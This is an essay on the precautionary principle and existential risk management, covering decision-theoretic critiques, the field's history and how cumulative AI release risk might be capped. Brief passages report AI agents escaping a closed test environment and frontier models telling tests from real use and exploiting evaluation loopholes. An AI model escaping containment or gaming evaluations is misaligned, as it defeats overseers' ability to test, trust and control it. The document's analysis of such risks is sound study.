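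Suppose officials want to avoid a collapse of the fruit harvest, which depends on bees. If a plausible mechanism counts as sufficient evidence, the pesticide triggers the rule because it may kill the bees, but a ban also triggers it because pests may then destroy the fruit. Officials therefore have to raise the standard of evidence. If field trials support the danger to bees and no comparable evidence supports the danger from pests, a rule that requires field trials recommends a ban without also forbidding it. If a ban on spraying while the trees are in flower would protect the harvest at lower cost, officials should choose that instead. But if the evidence for the two dangers is equally good, no standard will admit one and exclude the other, so officials have to look for a remedy that avoids both, and there may be no acceptable one.

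The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein's paralysis argument assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. Most versions do require a serious threat, but it is harder to say whether the risks are usually unequal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the European Environment Agency's case histories as evidence that they are, but the agency's 2001 collection contained only failures to act.

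### Is the principle redundant?

Other critics say that ordinary expected value reasoning is already cautious enough, since it gives great weight to enormous losses even when they are improbable.

The same method gives some extra protection against irreversible harm. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when people may learn more later, a reversible option has additional value because it keeps other options open. A cleared rainforest, for instance, is almost impossible to restore, so even someone with no special dislike of risk has a reason to wait before clearing one. But waiting can have irreversible effects too. Chisholm and Clarke give the example of greenhouse gases, which accumulate while governments delay and stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

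An expected value calculation still needs probabilities. The philosopher Greg Bognar would treat all outcomes as equally likely when there is too little information to estimate their probabilities. He argues that this gives the same answers as Gardiner's restricted maximin wherever that rule applies, and covers other cases too.

The dying lake example shows the weakness of this approach. Treatment is 7 better than doing nothing if it saves the lake, and 5 worse in each of the other two cases. If all three are equally likely, the average is (7 − 5 − 5) / 3 = −1, so doing nothing is better. But someone could just as well list two possibilities, that the treatment saves the lake or that it makes no difference. If these are equally likely, the average is (7 − 5) / 2 = +1, so treatment is better, even though nothing about the lake has changed. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for calculating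 with probabilities one does not have, as if every decision took place in a casino, where the probabilities are known.

Where reasonable probabilities exist, the redundancy objection has some force. Defenders answer that standard risk management allows precaution but does not require it, and that people often ignore small probabilities of disaster and give too much weight to immediate costs. Steel argues that if regulators keep making the same kind of serious error, society should look for a way to correct it. On this view, the principle is useful even to people who accept expected value in theory, because it counteracts a bias towards delaying precautions.

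### Peterson's impossibility result

Some critics call the principle irrational because it lets unfounded fears drive policy. Randall answers that the principle still requires evidence, though to a lower standard. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson argues that nobody can reasonably apply any version of the principle to decisions that may have fatal outcomes, because it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Randall's answer does not address this logical objection.

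In Peterson's framework people can say that one outcome is more likely than another, but cannot give numbers. "Fatal" means bad enough to bring the principle into play. Boyer-Kassem sets out the four conditions of the more powerful of Peterson's two theorems:

- **Precaution.** If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the act that is less likely to do so, provided that the chances are not negligible and the difference between them is large enough.
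- **Archimedean condition.** If a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better nonfatal outcome, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- **Total order.** It is possible to rank any two acts, and the rankings are consistent. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the state of the world, do not prefer the other.

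Peterson proved that these four conditions contradict one another. The main conflict is between precaution and the Archimedean condition. Suppose a pesticide may improve the harvest but may also kill 1,000 people a year. Light spraying makes both a good harvest and the deaths less likely than heavy spraying does. Under the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the chance of deaths exactly makes up for the lower chance of a good harvest, so that light and heavy spraying are equally good. But if that reduction is large enough for the precaution condition to apply, light spraying must be better.

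Boyer-Kassem rejects three of Peterson's assumptions. The theorem requires a full list of possible outcomes, but many people want to use the principle precisely when such a list is impossible. The Archimedean condition assumes that better harvests can make up for deaths, which supporters of precaution may deny. And Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Steel adds that when people have only rough judgments of likelihood, any claim that one thing would "exactly" make up for another is arbitrary.

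Later work has weakened some of these replies. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, drops total order and dominance, and allows for outcomes that nobody can compare in value or likelihood. He also replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker one, which requires only one pair of acts, with the same possible outcomes, where choosing the act more likely to end in catastrophe is acceptable. This still contradicts a minimal precautionary rule. To avoid the contradiction, a defender of the rule has to say that no such choice is ever acceptable. That is easier to believe about human extinction than about 1,000 deaths a year, which many countries accept from road travel.

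Most defenders want a less absolute principle, one that ignores either small differences in the risk of catastrophe or risks below some threshold. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) shows that both exceptions cause problems if the principle also allows some trade-offs.

If small differences in risk do not count, people can accept a slightly higher risk for a benefit, then do so again, and each step looks like an improvement. After enough steps the total increase is large, and the principle favours going back to the start, so the preferences are circular. A threshold avoids this, but regulators can then no longer judge policies one by one, because ten products may each fall below the threshold while their combined risk lies above it. Stefánsson notes that regulators would have to assess together all the policies they will ever consider, which is impossible.

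These results apply only to the principle as a rule for choosing between options. They do not affect rules about evidence or procedure, which Peterson was willing to keep. Stefánsson adds that they do not cover complete ignorance, in which people cannot even say which outcomes are more likely.

Stewart explores combining trade-offs and caution by applying them in turn. People first keep every option that has the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, and then use a more cautious rule to choose among those left. In the lake example, treatment has the higher expected value if its chance of saving the lake is above 5/12, or about 42%. If reasonable estimates range from 30% to 60%, both options remain and people use the cautious rule to choose between them. If every reasonable estimate is above 50%, only treatment remains.

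### Sunstein on unknown probabilities

More recently, Sunstein has examined maximin under Knightian uncertainty, the strict sense of uncertainty that Frank Knight wrote about in 1921. Sunstein is more sympathetic to maximin in this setting than his attack on strong precaution might suggest.

Economists have long objected that only someone with an infinite dislike of risk would follow the rule. It would be absurd to turn down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a tiny chance of disaster, but under Knightian uncertainty nobody knows that the chance of disaster is tiny. Other economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that such uncertainty exists, on the grounds that people's choices imply some estimate of the odds. Sunstein answers that one can also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors behave around cars, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the real ones.

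Sunstein thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Officials can often place a probability within a range, such as 1% to 5%, and sometimes a range is all they need. A regulation that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits is worth having even at the low end.

Even when the uncertainty is real, following maximin can be a mistake because of what it costs. For example, a society that faced 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to remove, might spend so much on even a few of them that it had nothing left for dangers that are extremely bad and 90% likely. The precautions may also create new risks. According to Sunstein, a government that did everything it could against the worst climate scenarios would push up energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment.

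Maximin also ignores the best outcomes, and a new technology may bring "miracles". Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst-case scenarios for artificial intelligence would mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. This directly challenges Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains they give up.

Sunstein therefore proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. This requires a rough idea of how large the gains and losses are, but no probabilities. If a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, a ban makes little sense even when nobody knows the odds. If the worst case is far worse than anything else and people lose little by avoiding it, maximin is attractive. When both the possible gain and the possible loss are enormous, Sunstein thinks no simple rule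 is adequate. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability, including one caused by AI, if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### The most defensible version

The principle gives more weight to avoiding harm than to securing gains. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar concede that good decision-making does not always require this, since heroes take grave risks for good reasons. They base the principle instead on the wish of modern societies to avoid imposing risks on people who have not consented to them. They cite the argument that playing Russian roulette with someone else's head is wrong without that person's consent, even if the chance of death is one in many millions.

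Applied without limit, a rule against exposing people to risk without their consent would forbid most activities, because they pose some small risk to strangers. Munthe makes a similar objection to any absolute ban on risking certain outcomes, even the extermination of humanity. Lack of consent is a good reason to give a danger extra weight, but it cannot settle every case by itself.

The most defensible version is therefore limited to catastrophes and applies the same test to the remedy as to the activity. Under this version, if credible scientific evidence indicates that an activity could cause a catastrophe, and nobody can reliably say how likely this is, authorities should take the least burdensome measure that would adequately reduce the danger. The measure must not create a comparable threat, and its full burden, including lost benefits, must be proportionate to the gravity and plausibility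 of the harm. This leaves some room for judgment about burdens, so the principle is less than the complete decision rule that Peterson attacked.

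## Existential risk management as a field

Even when the precautionary principle is limited to catastrophes, somebody has to judge which catastrophes are credible. Doctors and toxicologists did this for asbestos and saccharin. Existential risk researchers have done most of this work for threats to humanity's survival, and their field is about 25 years old, fairly small and divided over its methods.

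### From scientists' warnings to research institutes

Scientific warnings about human extinction first drew wide attention after the Second World War, as Beard and Torres recount in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024). In 1945 scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Two years later they introduced the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close they think the world is to destroying itself. In 1955 Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

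In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sunlight. Their idea helped prompt research on whether soot from burning cities could also block sunlight after a nuclear war, causing a "nuclear winter" in which crops fail worldwide. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who worked on the models, published the warning in a popular magazine before the scientific paper came out. Although nobody had observed a nuclear winter, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation.

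Most of these scientists studied a single danger and followed it from cause to disaster. Beard and Torres date the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated all threats to humanity's future as one class. Bostrom sorted these threats by outcome. In a "bang", for example, humanity dies out suddenly, while in a "crunch" people survive but can never develop much further. He proposed a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

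Two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous. The new field mostly asked instead how to develop them safely, because its founders hoped that the same technologies would bring an extraordinarily good future.

Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The Oxford institute closed in 2024, but other organizations have continued the work. In June 2025 the Future of Life Institute and the Federation of American Scientists held a meeting on the dangers of combining AI with biology, which led to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). The federation published a broader study of AI and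 global risk in May 2026. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers threats including the breakdown of the Earth's natural systems.

### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres describe three overlapping waves of research, which share many of the same people. The first was transhumanist. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, such as ageing. Many early researchers combined this with total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize the total well-being in the universe, partly by bringing many more happy people into existence.

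The second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that began around 2009 and tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available. Many of its members adopted longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future because most people who will ever live may live then. Sagan calculated that if humanity survives on Earth for another 10 million years, some 500 trillion people could still be born. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, in expectation,

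500,000,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 5,000,000 lives.

Some readers take this as proof that reducing existential risk should come before almost everything else. Others think the method must be flawed if such a tiny change in probability can outweigh the lives of millions of people alive today. Despite this disagreement, the movement brought the field a great deal of money and many new researchers. It favoured work on AI safety and engineered pandemics because few people were working on these problems and extra effort might help, not necessarily because they were the likeliest catastrophes.

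The third wave, which brought in specialists in disasters, ecology and public policy, looks at whole systems. Its researchers doubt that a catastrophe will have one main cause. A moderate shock may be enough to bring down an already fragile society, so they study the fragility as well as the shock. They also disagree more openly about ethics, and many reject the aim of maximizing future value.

### How big the field is

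For their 2025 review, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They clustered documents that cite the same works and removed clusters on unrelated subjects, leaving 1,105 documents in ten clusters. These include AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, and food supply after a disaster. Annual output rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, of which roughly a quarter concerned AI.

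Authors in the United States and Britain account for about 60% of the publications. In two of the clusters, the founding texts and the work on food supply, a small group of people wrote most of the documents. Authorship is less concentrated in the other clusters. Judging by first names, about three quarters of the authors are men, as are the ten most prolific.

These figures describe the people who use the field's vocabulary, not everyone who works on such threats. Research on nuclear war is decades older and mostly does not use the two phrases, so it has no cluster of its own. Ecological collapse and asteroids are also largely missing. Much technical work on AI safety appears on internet forums that the catalogue does not cover. The search also picked up papers in which "existential risk" meant a danger to one patient or one industry, and the authors could not remove them all.

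### Putting numbers on unprecedented events

For some natural disasters, researchers can work from a physical record. Geological evidence suggests that the largest class of volcanic eruption has a chance of about 0.0067% a year, or once in roughly 15,000 years. No such record exists for AI, so estimates depend on judgment:

| Year | Who estimated | What they estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
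| 2003 | Martin Rees, astronomer | Civilization survives the next 100 years | 50% |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad" | 5% (median) |
| 2019 | 296 AI researchers | A similar question | 2% (median) |
| 2020 | Toby Ord, philosopher | Existential catastrophe from any cause within 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| 2022 | 559 AI researchers | Same question as in 2016 | 5% (median) |

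The survey figures come from *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organization RAND. It also cites a study in which 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 5%.

The numbers are hard to compare. "Extremely bad" includes extinction and other outcomes, and Ord's 1 in 6 includes disasters that leave survivors, although journalists have often reported it as the chance of extinction. The estimates are also not independent, since Ord drew on a survey of AI researchers for his figure on AI. People who build AI systems have no special training in predicting how those systems will affect society. Still, it would be odd to ignore a 5% median among the people closest to the technology.

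Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on simple surveys. Ezra Karger and colleagues adapted forecasting techniques to global risks, and their work led to the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Forecasters usually earn trust through a record of correct predictions, but no such record is possible for extinction, and success at predicting elections or prices may not carry over to it.

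Other methods don't use probabilities. In a horizon scan, experts look for dangers that other people have overlooked. One scan published in 2024 listed 15 catastrophes that might reach a global scale. Horizon scans reduce ignorance about what could happen, but they don't show which dangers to spend money on first.

Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about each threat, such as how it could lead to disaster and where people could intervene, instead of building their own assessment around probabilities. For new threats like AI, the evidence is so thin that they would have little confidence in an estimate from any source, including a panel of experts. They also thought that ranking asteroids, pandemics and AI by a single number would hide more than it showed.

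### An engineered pandemic, layer by layer

Many researchers now divide a risk into four parts, as climate scientists do. The *hazard* is what does the damage, *vulnerability* is whatever makes a society easy to damage, and *exposure* is the contact between the two. The *response* is what people do about the risk, which may make it worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a similar division into threat, vulnerability and consequence.

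An engineered pandemic illustrates the division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. According to the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a study funded by Finland's foreign ministry, a natural disease is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. Scientists attribute only 31 of the 833 known extinctions of plant and animal species since 1500 to infectious disease, and other factors contributed to those too. A very deadly germ tends to kill its hosts before they can pass it on, but biotechnology may allow somebody to design one without this limitation. That germ would be the hazard. Air travel would increase exposure, and a shortage of vaccines or a food supply that fails when workers stay at home would be vulnerabilities.

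Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg sort the possible defences into three layers:

- **Prevention** stops the outbreak from starting. Governments can make laboratories safer and keep dangerous techniques away from people who would misuse them.
- **Response** stops an outbreak from becoming a global catastrophe. It depends on detecting the disease early and developing vaccines and treatments quickly.
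- **Resilience** stops a global catastrophe from becoming extinction or permanent collapse. Stored supplies would help, as would isolated communities, and some researchers have studied islands as refuges.

Suppose there is a 10% chance this century that such a germ escapes, a 20% chance that the response then fails, and a 1% chance that humanity never recovers from the resulting catastrophe. The chance of an existential catastrophe is

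0.10 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the result, so a government can start with whichever layer is cheapest to improve. The layers can also fail together. A germ designed to spread unnoticed would defeat early detection, and would probably reach the refuges as well.

Advanced AI fits this scheme less well. Willis and colleagues list ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist, human oversight, and the ability to withdraw a system that misbehaves. Under response and recovery they write "not applicable", because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. If response and recovery offer no protection, the last factor in the multiplication is close to 1 and prevention has to provide nearly all of it, which is much of the reason people propose a halt for AI and not for most other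 threats.

### What governments have taken up

The United States has gone further than most countries. In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, and Congress passed a version of it that December. Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's and would exclude, for example, a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

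The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. They must then supplement the government's emergency plans with a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year, and the department must tell Congress what else the country needs to be ready.

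RAND's 2024 assessment covered AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They expected AI mainly to amplify other dangers. It could, for example, help someone design a pathogen or give a military leader false warning of a nuclear attack.

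They were much more doubtful about AI taking control from humans. They found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years, and described the scenarios as thought exercises rather than concerns based on evidence. Elsewhere they warn readers not to confuse low confidence with low probability. That warning applies here too, because a lack of evidence that something can happen does not show that it can't. The finding is also dated, since leading models can now complete far longer tasks than they could in 2024. This removes one reason for thinking a takeover is distant, though it does not show that one is coming.

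Their recommendations are only partly precautionary. They recommend that governments plan for a threat once "adequate evidence" supports the assessment of it, and fund research where it does not. They found little evidence of any kind about AI, so research would come before planning in that case. But they also want governments to adapt their planning to uncertainty that no research will remove, and they do not say how much protection that uncertainty would justify.

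In September 2024 Global Shield, a new advocacy group, brought members of Congress together with FEMA and RAND staff to discuss how to carry out the act, according to Founders Pledge, which helped fund the group. By 2026 FEMA's future was in question. KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026) explains that a review council recommended that states lead in managing disasters while FEMA concentrates on standards, coordination and support in catastrophes. That might suit the act's purpose, but the federal audit office, GAO, was meanwhile urging FEMA to issue a strategic plan with clear goals and work out what staff it needs.

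Elsewhere, governments have mostly acknowledged existential risk in documents without acting on it. Jehn and colleagues report that many national risk assessments still leave out global catastrophes. United Nations members drafted the Pact for the Future in 2024, which mentions existential risks and calls for countries to govern long-term risks together, but members have put little of it into practice.

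### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. They point out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years in which people live sustainably and as equals without much new technology. Most people would not put these in the same category. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism.

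Later definitions refer more neutrally to losing humanity's "potential". Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody can identify threats to this potential without first deciding what it is. Ord suggests making humanity safe first and then reflecting at length on what future to aim for. But people would need a view of which futures are bad before they could know what to make humanity safe from.

Cremer and Kemp also object to the field's methods. Researchers often ask whether a given hazard could kill everyone by itself. They think this question favours speculative threats such as AI over climate change, because one can always imagine a complete path to extinction from a speculative threat, whereas data limit the plausible scenarios for climate change. They would ask how much each process adds to the overall danger, given how fragile societies already are.

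Their third worry is "response risk", the possibility that a remedy does more harm than good. Bostrom has argued that preventing some technological catastrophes might require surveillance of everyone, which an authoritarian government could abuse. This is a larger version of the concern that precaution has downsides. Cremer and Kemp nevertheless complain that the field has been too slow to consider halting AI research, even though a halt would also need enforcing and so might carry response risk. They criticize Ord for naming AI as the greatest existential risk and then recommending research on making advanced AI safe, instead of delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control.

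The moral objection to the field is weakest when applied to the study of extinction. Beard and Torres say that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction, or even allowing it, and Cremer and Kemp accept that there are strong non-utilitarian reasons to care about it. The risk researcher Seth Baum has argued that concern for people in the near future is enough to justify most measures against global catastrophes. The objection is much stronger when researchers count technological stagnation as a catastrophe, or when they cite trillions of possible future people to justify a sacrifice now.

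One could also reply that these scholars are exploring ideas, so it matters little whether their values are typical. Cremer and Kemp answer that the scholars actively seek influence and have had some, including on a report by the UN secretary-general. The third wave had already taken up much of the criticism of the field's methods by 2020. The older approach does give researchers the clear task of finding the path to disaster and blocking it. A model with dozens of interacting systems may be more realistic, but an official using it may still not know where to begin.

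Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of which futures are worth having, and letting the public deliberate about which risks to accept. The European Commission's procedure similarly separates the roles of scientists and politicians.

### Research or management?

Existential risk management is still mainly research. Willis and colleagues use a framework that divides risk governance into preassessment, appraisal, evaluation and management, and place their study largely in the first two stages. Jehn and colleagues compare the field with disaster risk reduction, whose researchers meet regularly with the people who run emergency services, share standard frameworks with them and have strong links to national agencies. Existential risk research has no journal of its own and no standard way of assessing a risk. Most government agencies deal with one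 type of hazard, so few officials are responsible for catastrophes in general.

Astronomers track asteroids and health agencies prepare for pandemics, but this work mostly belongs to older professions with their own methods and budgets. AI has no equivalent profession with decades of practice. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, researchers asked 24 American specialists in early 2025 to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds of questions. The specialists doubted that most of the measures were either feasible or desirable, and their doubts grew with each round.

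## How managing existential risk differs from regulating a chemical or a drug

People who manage existential risks often lack three advantages that regulators of chemicals and medicines have. These regulators can usually correct a mistake, even if they do it late. Britain banned asbestos a century after the first official warning, and there were still workers to protect. Regulators also know which product they are judging and what will happen if they keep it off the market.

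### Learning from failure

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* traces people's attitudes to danger to long experience with recurring hazards, such as poisonous food, car accidents, epidemics, and industrial disasters like Chernobyl and Bhopal. People learned to manage these by trial and error, since even the worst left survivors who could find out what had gone wrong. An existential catastrophe gives nobody that chance, so the protection has to work the first time.

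A drug company can give a new medicine to a few volunteers and stop if they fall ill, but nobody can try out an existential catastrophe on a small scale. Bostrom considers the first atomic bomb test the first existential risk that people created. Some of those involved feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they could assess that danger only in theory. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people can act only on the best estimate they have at the time.

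The obvious reply is that other failures would probably come before an AI catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026, people were able to study how it had happened. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne think that a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on powerful AI. They compare such an accident with those at nuclear power stations.

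In a commentary on their work, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh agrees about sudden disasters but points to another kind of danger that may give no such warning. She uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. An accumulative risk grows as people build AI into connected institutions, which gradually become fragile until a shock brings them down.

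Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. For decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble did no wider damage and gave nobody a reason to tighten the rules. Eventually reserves were so low that the whole system was vulnerable. Since the financial crisis, central banks have run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh would like similar tests of how well society could withstand AI failures, but researchers have not developed them yet.

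Waiting for an accident is also a poor plan, because the accident would have to be bad enough to provoke a ban and mild enough for humanity to survive it. Vredenburgh adds that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means to protect everyone else.

Laboratory tests are a safer way to learn about AI risks than accidents, but they are becoming less informative. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), frontier models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers can still learn a good deal from near misses and tests, but a clean record is weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a chemical, which does not behave differently because it is being tested.

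### What counts as one activity

A law on pesticides or asbestos names a substance, and officials assess that substance. AI development has no such natural unit. Officials could assess a single model, everything one company builds, or the whole industry. Risk management standards tell organizations to begin by defining a system's purpose and boundaries. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that even a single frontier system's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

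Whether the precautionary principle applies can depend on whether decisions are assessed separately or together. In *Time for caution*, Thoma (2022) observes that risks serious enough to trigger the principle typically build up over time. Someone who applies it to each decision separately may never find one risky enough to stop, yet end up running a very large risk. Vredenburgh applies this problem to AI.

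Suppose that each release of a new frontier model has a 0.5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that authorities act only on risks of 1% or more. No single release triggers the rule. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 releases is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.61 = 0.39,

or about 39%. The total passes 1% with the third release.

This calculation treats the releases as independent. The total risk is lower if a single unknown fact about AI determines whether all the models are safe, because each release that goes well is then evidence that the next one will too. But the risk per release may rise if each model is more capable than the last, which would make the total higher.

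Vredenburgh argues that if decision-makers judge a release by itself, the principle will probably support going ahead, because the added risk is tiny and the benefits are significant. If they judge the whole series of releases, it will probably support caution. The principle does not specify which view to take. Vredenburgh expects cultural and other factors to decide how far ahead politicians look, and their record on climate change makes her pessimistic.

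The same difficulty arises with time. *Pascal's mugging*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Whether the risk falls below a threshold can depend entirely on which time period is used.

AI companies already face a version of this problem. They often judge a new model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to some baseline. This makes sense because a model that merely matches what people can get cheaply elsewhere adds little danger. But the assessment depends heavily on the baseline. If each model in a series is slightly more dangerous than the last, the tenth may look almost harmless compared with the ninth but alarming compared with a world without modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them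 inconsistent about which baseline they use.

Some policies let a company weaken its safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains how this could increase total risk. A company can easily misjudge a competitor's model, and accidents become more common as more people use poorly protected systems. One careless release could also lead many companies to lower their standards at once. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a "slippery slope", because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread and a new one can look acceptable by comparison.

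Fixing the baseline at a past date would prevent this drift. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, objects that a fixed standard could put developers who follow it at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

A more direct remedy is a cap on total risk. If the cap were 5%, developers could make ten releases at 0.5% each, for a total of 4.9%, but not an eleventh, which would bring it to 5.4%. By Thoma's argument, even a cap might fail because the limit would be vague in practice, so one more release would never seem to make the difference. People also tend to ignore risks they have already survived. After ten releases without a disaster, the eleventh would still carry a risk of only 0.5%, and officials would find it hard to explain why they allowed the tenth and not this one.

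One answer is to make the cap hard to change. In *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*, Martimort and Guillouet model the principle as a cap on an activity that nobody can adjust for a fixed period. Another answer is to limit how fast the risk may grow, an idea raised in the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*. A developer who can get past a test of each release by taking smaller steps would still be bound by a limit on the rate. The limit would have to cover the whole industry, since ten companies that each add 1% in a month add about 10% together.

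Greenhouse gases pose a similar problem because they build up from countless small sources, and some governments have responded by limiting total emissions. Officials can measure emissions in tonnes, but nobody can measure a model's existential risk to within half a percentage point. A workable cap on AI would therefore have to apply to something measurable, such as computing power, that corresponds only roughly to the danger.

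### When to stop checking

Every regulator has to decide when to stop investigating. Another trial would always reveal a little more about a new medicine, but patients are waiting, so licensing rules set a standard of evidence and the regulator decides once a company has met it. Nobody can prove that the standard is exactly right, but it is good enough, because at some point reaching a decision matters more than further certainty.

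Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that existential risks seem to remove this stopping point. If the possible harm is losing everything, or almost everything, of value, it is hard to see what could be more important than making sure it doesn't happen. Each existential risk then resembles a black hole that pulls in all the time and money people could have used for anything else. Steel's efficiency requirement doesn't help, because it requires people to use as few resources as possible to reach a given level of precaution but doesn't specify which level to choose.

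Munthe compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as religious believers because even a small chance of an eternal reward outweighs anything they give up on earth. Munthe asks why a vague possibility of eternal torment in hell does not justify going to mass, if a vague possibility of human extinction justifies enormous efforts.

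Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on existential risk, published three replies in 2016. The first is the standard objection that Pascal's wager doesn't support any particular course of action, because religions disagree about how to escape damnation. Munthe answers that people can imagine just as many routes to extinction, which call for different measures. He argues that the case for attending to existential risk therefore supports either no particular measure or spending everything on the first threat that comes to mind. The second option would be no more reasonable than devoting one's life to the first religion one comes across.

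Häggström's second reply is that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for hell. Munthe objects that this requires a cut-off in evidence below which people may ignore a danger, and that any cut-off looks arbitrary. A cut-off also fits badly with the case for existential risk research, which depends on taking vast harms seriously despite great uncertainty. And people can't say how much evidence is enough until they know how much effort they should put into clarifying a threat, which is the original question.

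Häggström says he wants only moderate efforts, and he believes other advocates do too. Munthe doubts this, since Bostrom has called for making existential risk a global priority. Even if Häggström is right, advocates still have to explain why such an enormous harm justifies only moderate efforts.

The second reply is stronger than Munthe allows, at least for AI. According to *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, most people who work on AI safety do not consider the risk extremely remote, and a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 is nothing like Pascal's. Ordinary reasoning is enough to justify spending money on a danger of that size. This answers the comparison with Pascal but does not settle how much to spend, and a higher probability makes the black hole problem worse.

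*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, another post on the forum, gives a reason for moderation that does not rely on a cut-off. People who pick the option that looks best will often pick one they have overvalued, and the error is likely to be larger for more speculative options. This is a reason to discount speculative projects, including some meant to prevent extinction, without ignoring the threat.

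Munthe suggests two solutions. The first is to look for an amount of investigation that is "good enough", meaning that it leads to a reasonably well-founded decision without giving up too much. Suppose a new farm biotechnology might harm wildlife, and people can use it at once, never use it, or first investigate it for one of eight lengths of time. If one of those lengths is good enough, investigating for less time would be irresponsible, and investigating for longer would be much harder to justify. The second solution is to consider what people already have. Patients with a serious illness and no treatment have more reason to accept an uncertain new drug than patients who already have a decent treatment.

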